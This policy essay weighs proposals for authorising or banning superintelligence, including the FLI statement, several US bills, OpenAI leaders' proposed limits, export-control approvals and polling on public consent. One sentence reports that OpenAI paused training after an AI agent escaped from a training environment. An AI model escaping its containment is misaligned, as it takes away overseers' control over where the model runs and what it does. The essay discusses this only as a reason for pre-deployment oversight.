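In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want its development prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". The statement requires the public's agreement but doesn't specify which public, how to measure its agreement, or how much would be enough.

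Members of the US Congress have proposed more definite procedures. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. He had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that inaction "leaves private technology companies to regulate themselves". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares his bill with the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

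This resembles the difference between opt-in and opt-out. If the regulator says nothing, a company can't release a model under MONITOR but apparently can under FRONTIER, which contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. Its sponsors call it a minimum that states may exceed, and Representative Sara Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

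Senator Bernie Sanders would take the decision away from regulators. In September he unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They did write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

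| Proposal | Who would authorize | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Scientists and the public, by an unspecified procedure | Unspecified, presumably humanity |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, before each release | The American public |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, through standards and a power to block | The American public |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The American public |
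| Sanders's ban | Nobody, because Congress would forbid superintelligence | The American public |
| OpenAI leaders' limits | AI labs at first, "society" on the largest question | Humanity |

An agreement among labs to share limits would keep a cautious company from falling behind. OpenAI, for example, says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". But the parties to the agreement would be the companies imposing the risk. Everyone else would be affected but not included, like the subcontracted workers in the Hyundai talks.

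The timing of approval matters too. OpenAI paused because an AI agent had escaped from a training environment. Approval required only before release would come too late to prevent such an accident. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better because it would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

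### Approval without a vote

The US government already approves some model releases. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to require a license for public distribution of an Anthropic frontier model, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). OpenAI then limited the launch of another model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration formalized government approval when it cleared that model for broad release in July.

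There is also an executive order, but the review it sets up is voluntary. Five Democratic senators criticized the oversight as unpredictable and its standards as opaque in Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). An elected president has some authority to act for the public, but voters can't easily judge a decision made by standards they haven't seen. And an official who applies export controls mainly asks whether a model would help foreign adversaries. A statute like MONITOR would at least let Congress debate the standards openly.

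### The other 96 percent

About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. If Congress allowed a model that might cause a global catastrophe, it could claim to have accepted the risk for Americans, but not for Nigerians or Indonesians. Forbidding such a model requires less authority than allowing it, just as refusal requires less authority than consent in research. A ban would impose no new risk on foreigners, though it might deprive them of benefits or leave the work to less careful developers abroad.

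Barrett reports that on the day Sanders unveiled his bill, technology executives urged the United Nations to act. The UN includes nearly every country, but many member governments don't answer to their own citizens. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu's 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. Requiring every government to agree would bring back the problem of unanimity, since any of the 193 members could hold out.

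A global citizens' assembly would avoid some of these problems. In 2021 organizers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change, but governments had no duty to follow their advice. A treaty among the countries able to build the most capable systems, with seats for other countries, is probably more realistic. It would be better than one country deciding alone, but it would not mean that the world had consented.

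### Measuring public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that superintelligence currently has little public support. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi) reports that 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes the poll's options more fully. The 64 percent thought that developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. This position is close to the statement but leaves out its condition of public buy-in. The 5 percent supported "fast, unregulated development", a description that many people who are fairly content with current policy would reject.

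The wording of a poll question can change the results a great deal. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and 62 percent said no. He asked others whether it should "forbid" them, and only 46 percent said yes. If a prohibition on superintelligence depended on polls, each side would try to write the question. A referendum has this problem too, but both sides can argue about the wording in public beforehand, and voters know that their answer will have consequences.

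### People harmed by waiting

Delay can also harm people who never agreed to it. Suppose a five-year pause postpones treatments that would save a million lives a year, so five million more people die. If the pause reduces the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves, on average, eight million of the eight billion people alive today. If it reduces the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it saves 800,000 and causes more deaths than it prevents.

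Hansson would object to deciding the matter by comparing total benefits and harms, but the patients could also object under his approach, because a pause might benefit everyone except them. Defenders of a pause can reply that failing to provide a treatment is different from exposing someone to a new danger. This is a fair defense for a company that decides not to build something, but a weaker one for a government that forbids others to build it, because the government is then actively keeping the treatment from people who want it.

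A legislature can take responsibility for that decision, and voters can make it reconsider. This favors a temporary pause, which expires unless legislators renew it, over a permanent ban like the one in Sanders's bill. Each renewal would require them to look again at the evidence on safety and at what patients had lost by waiting.
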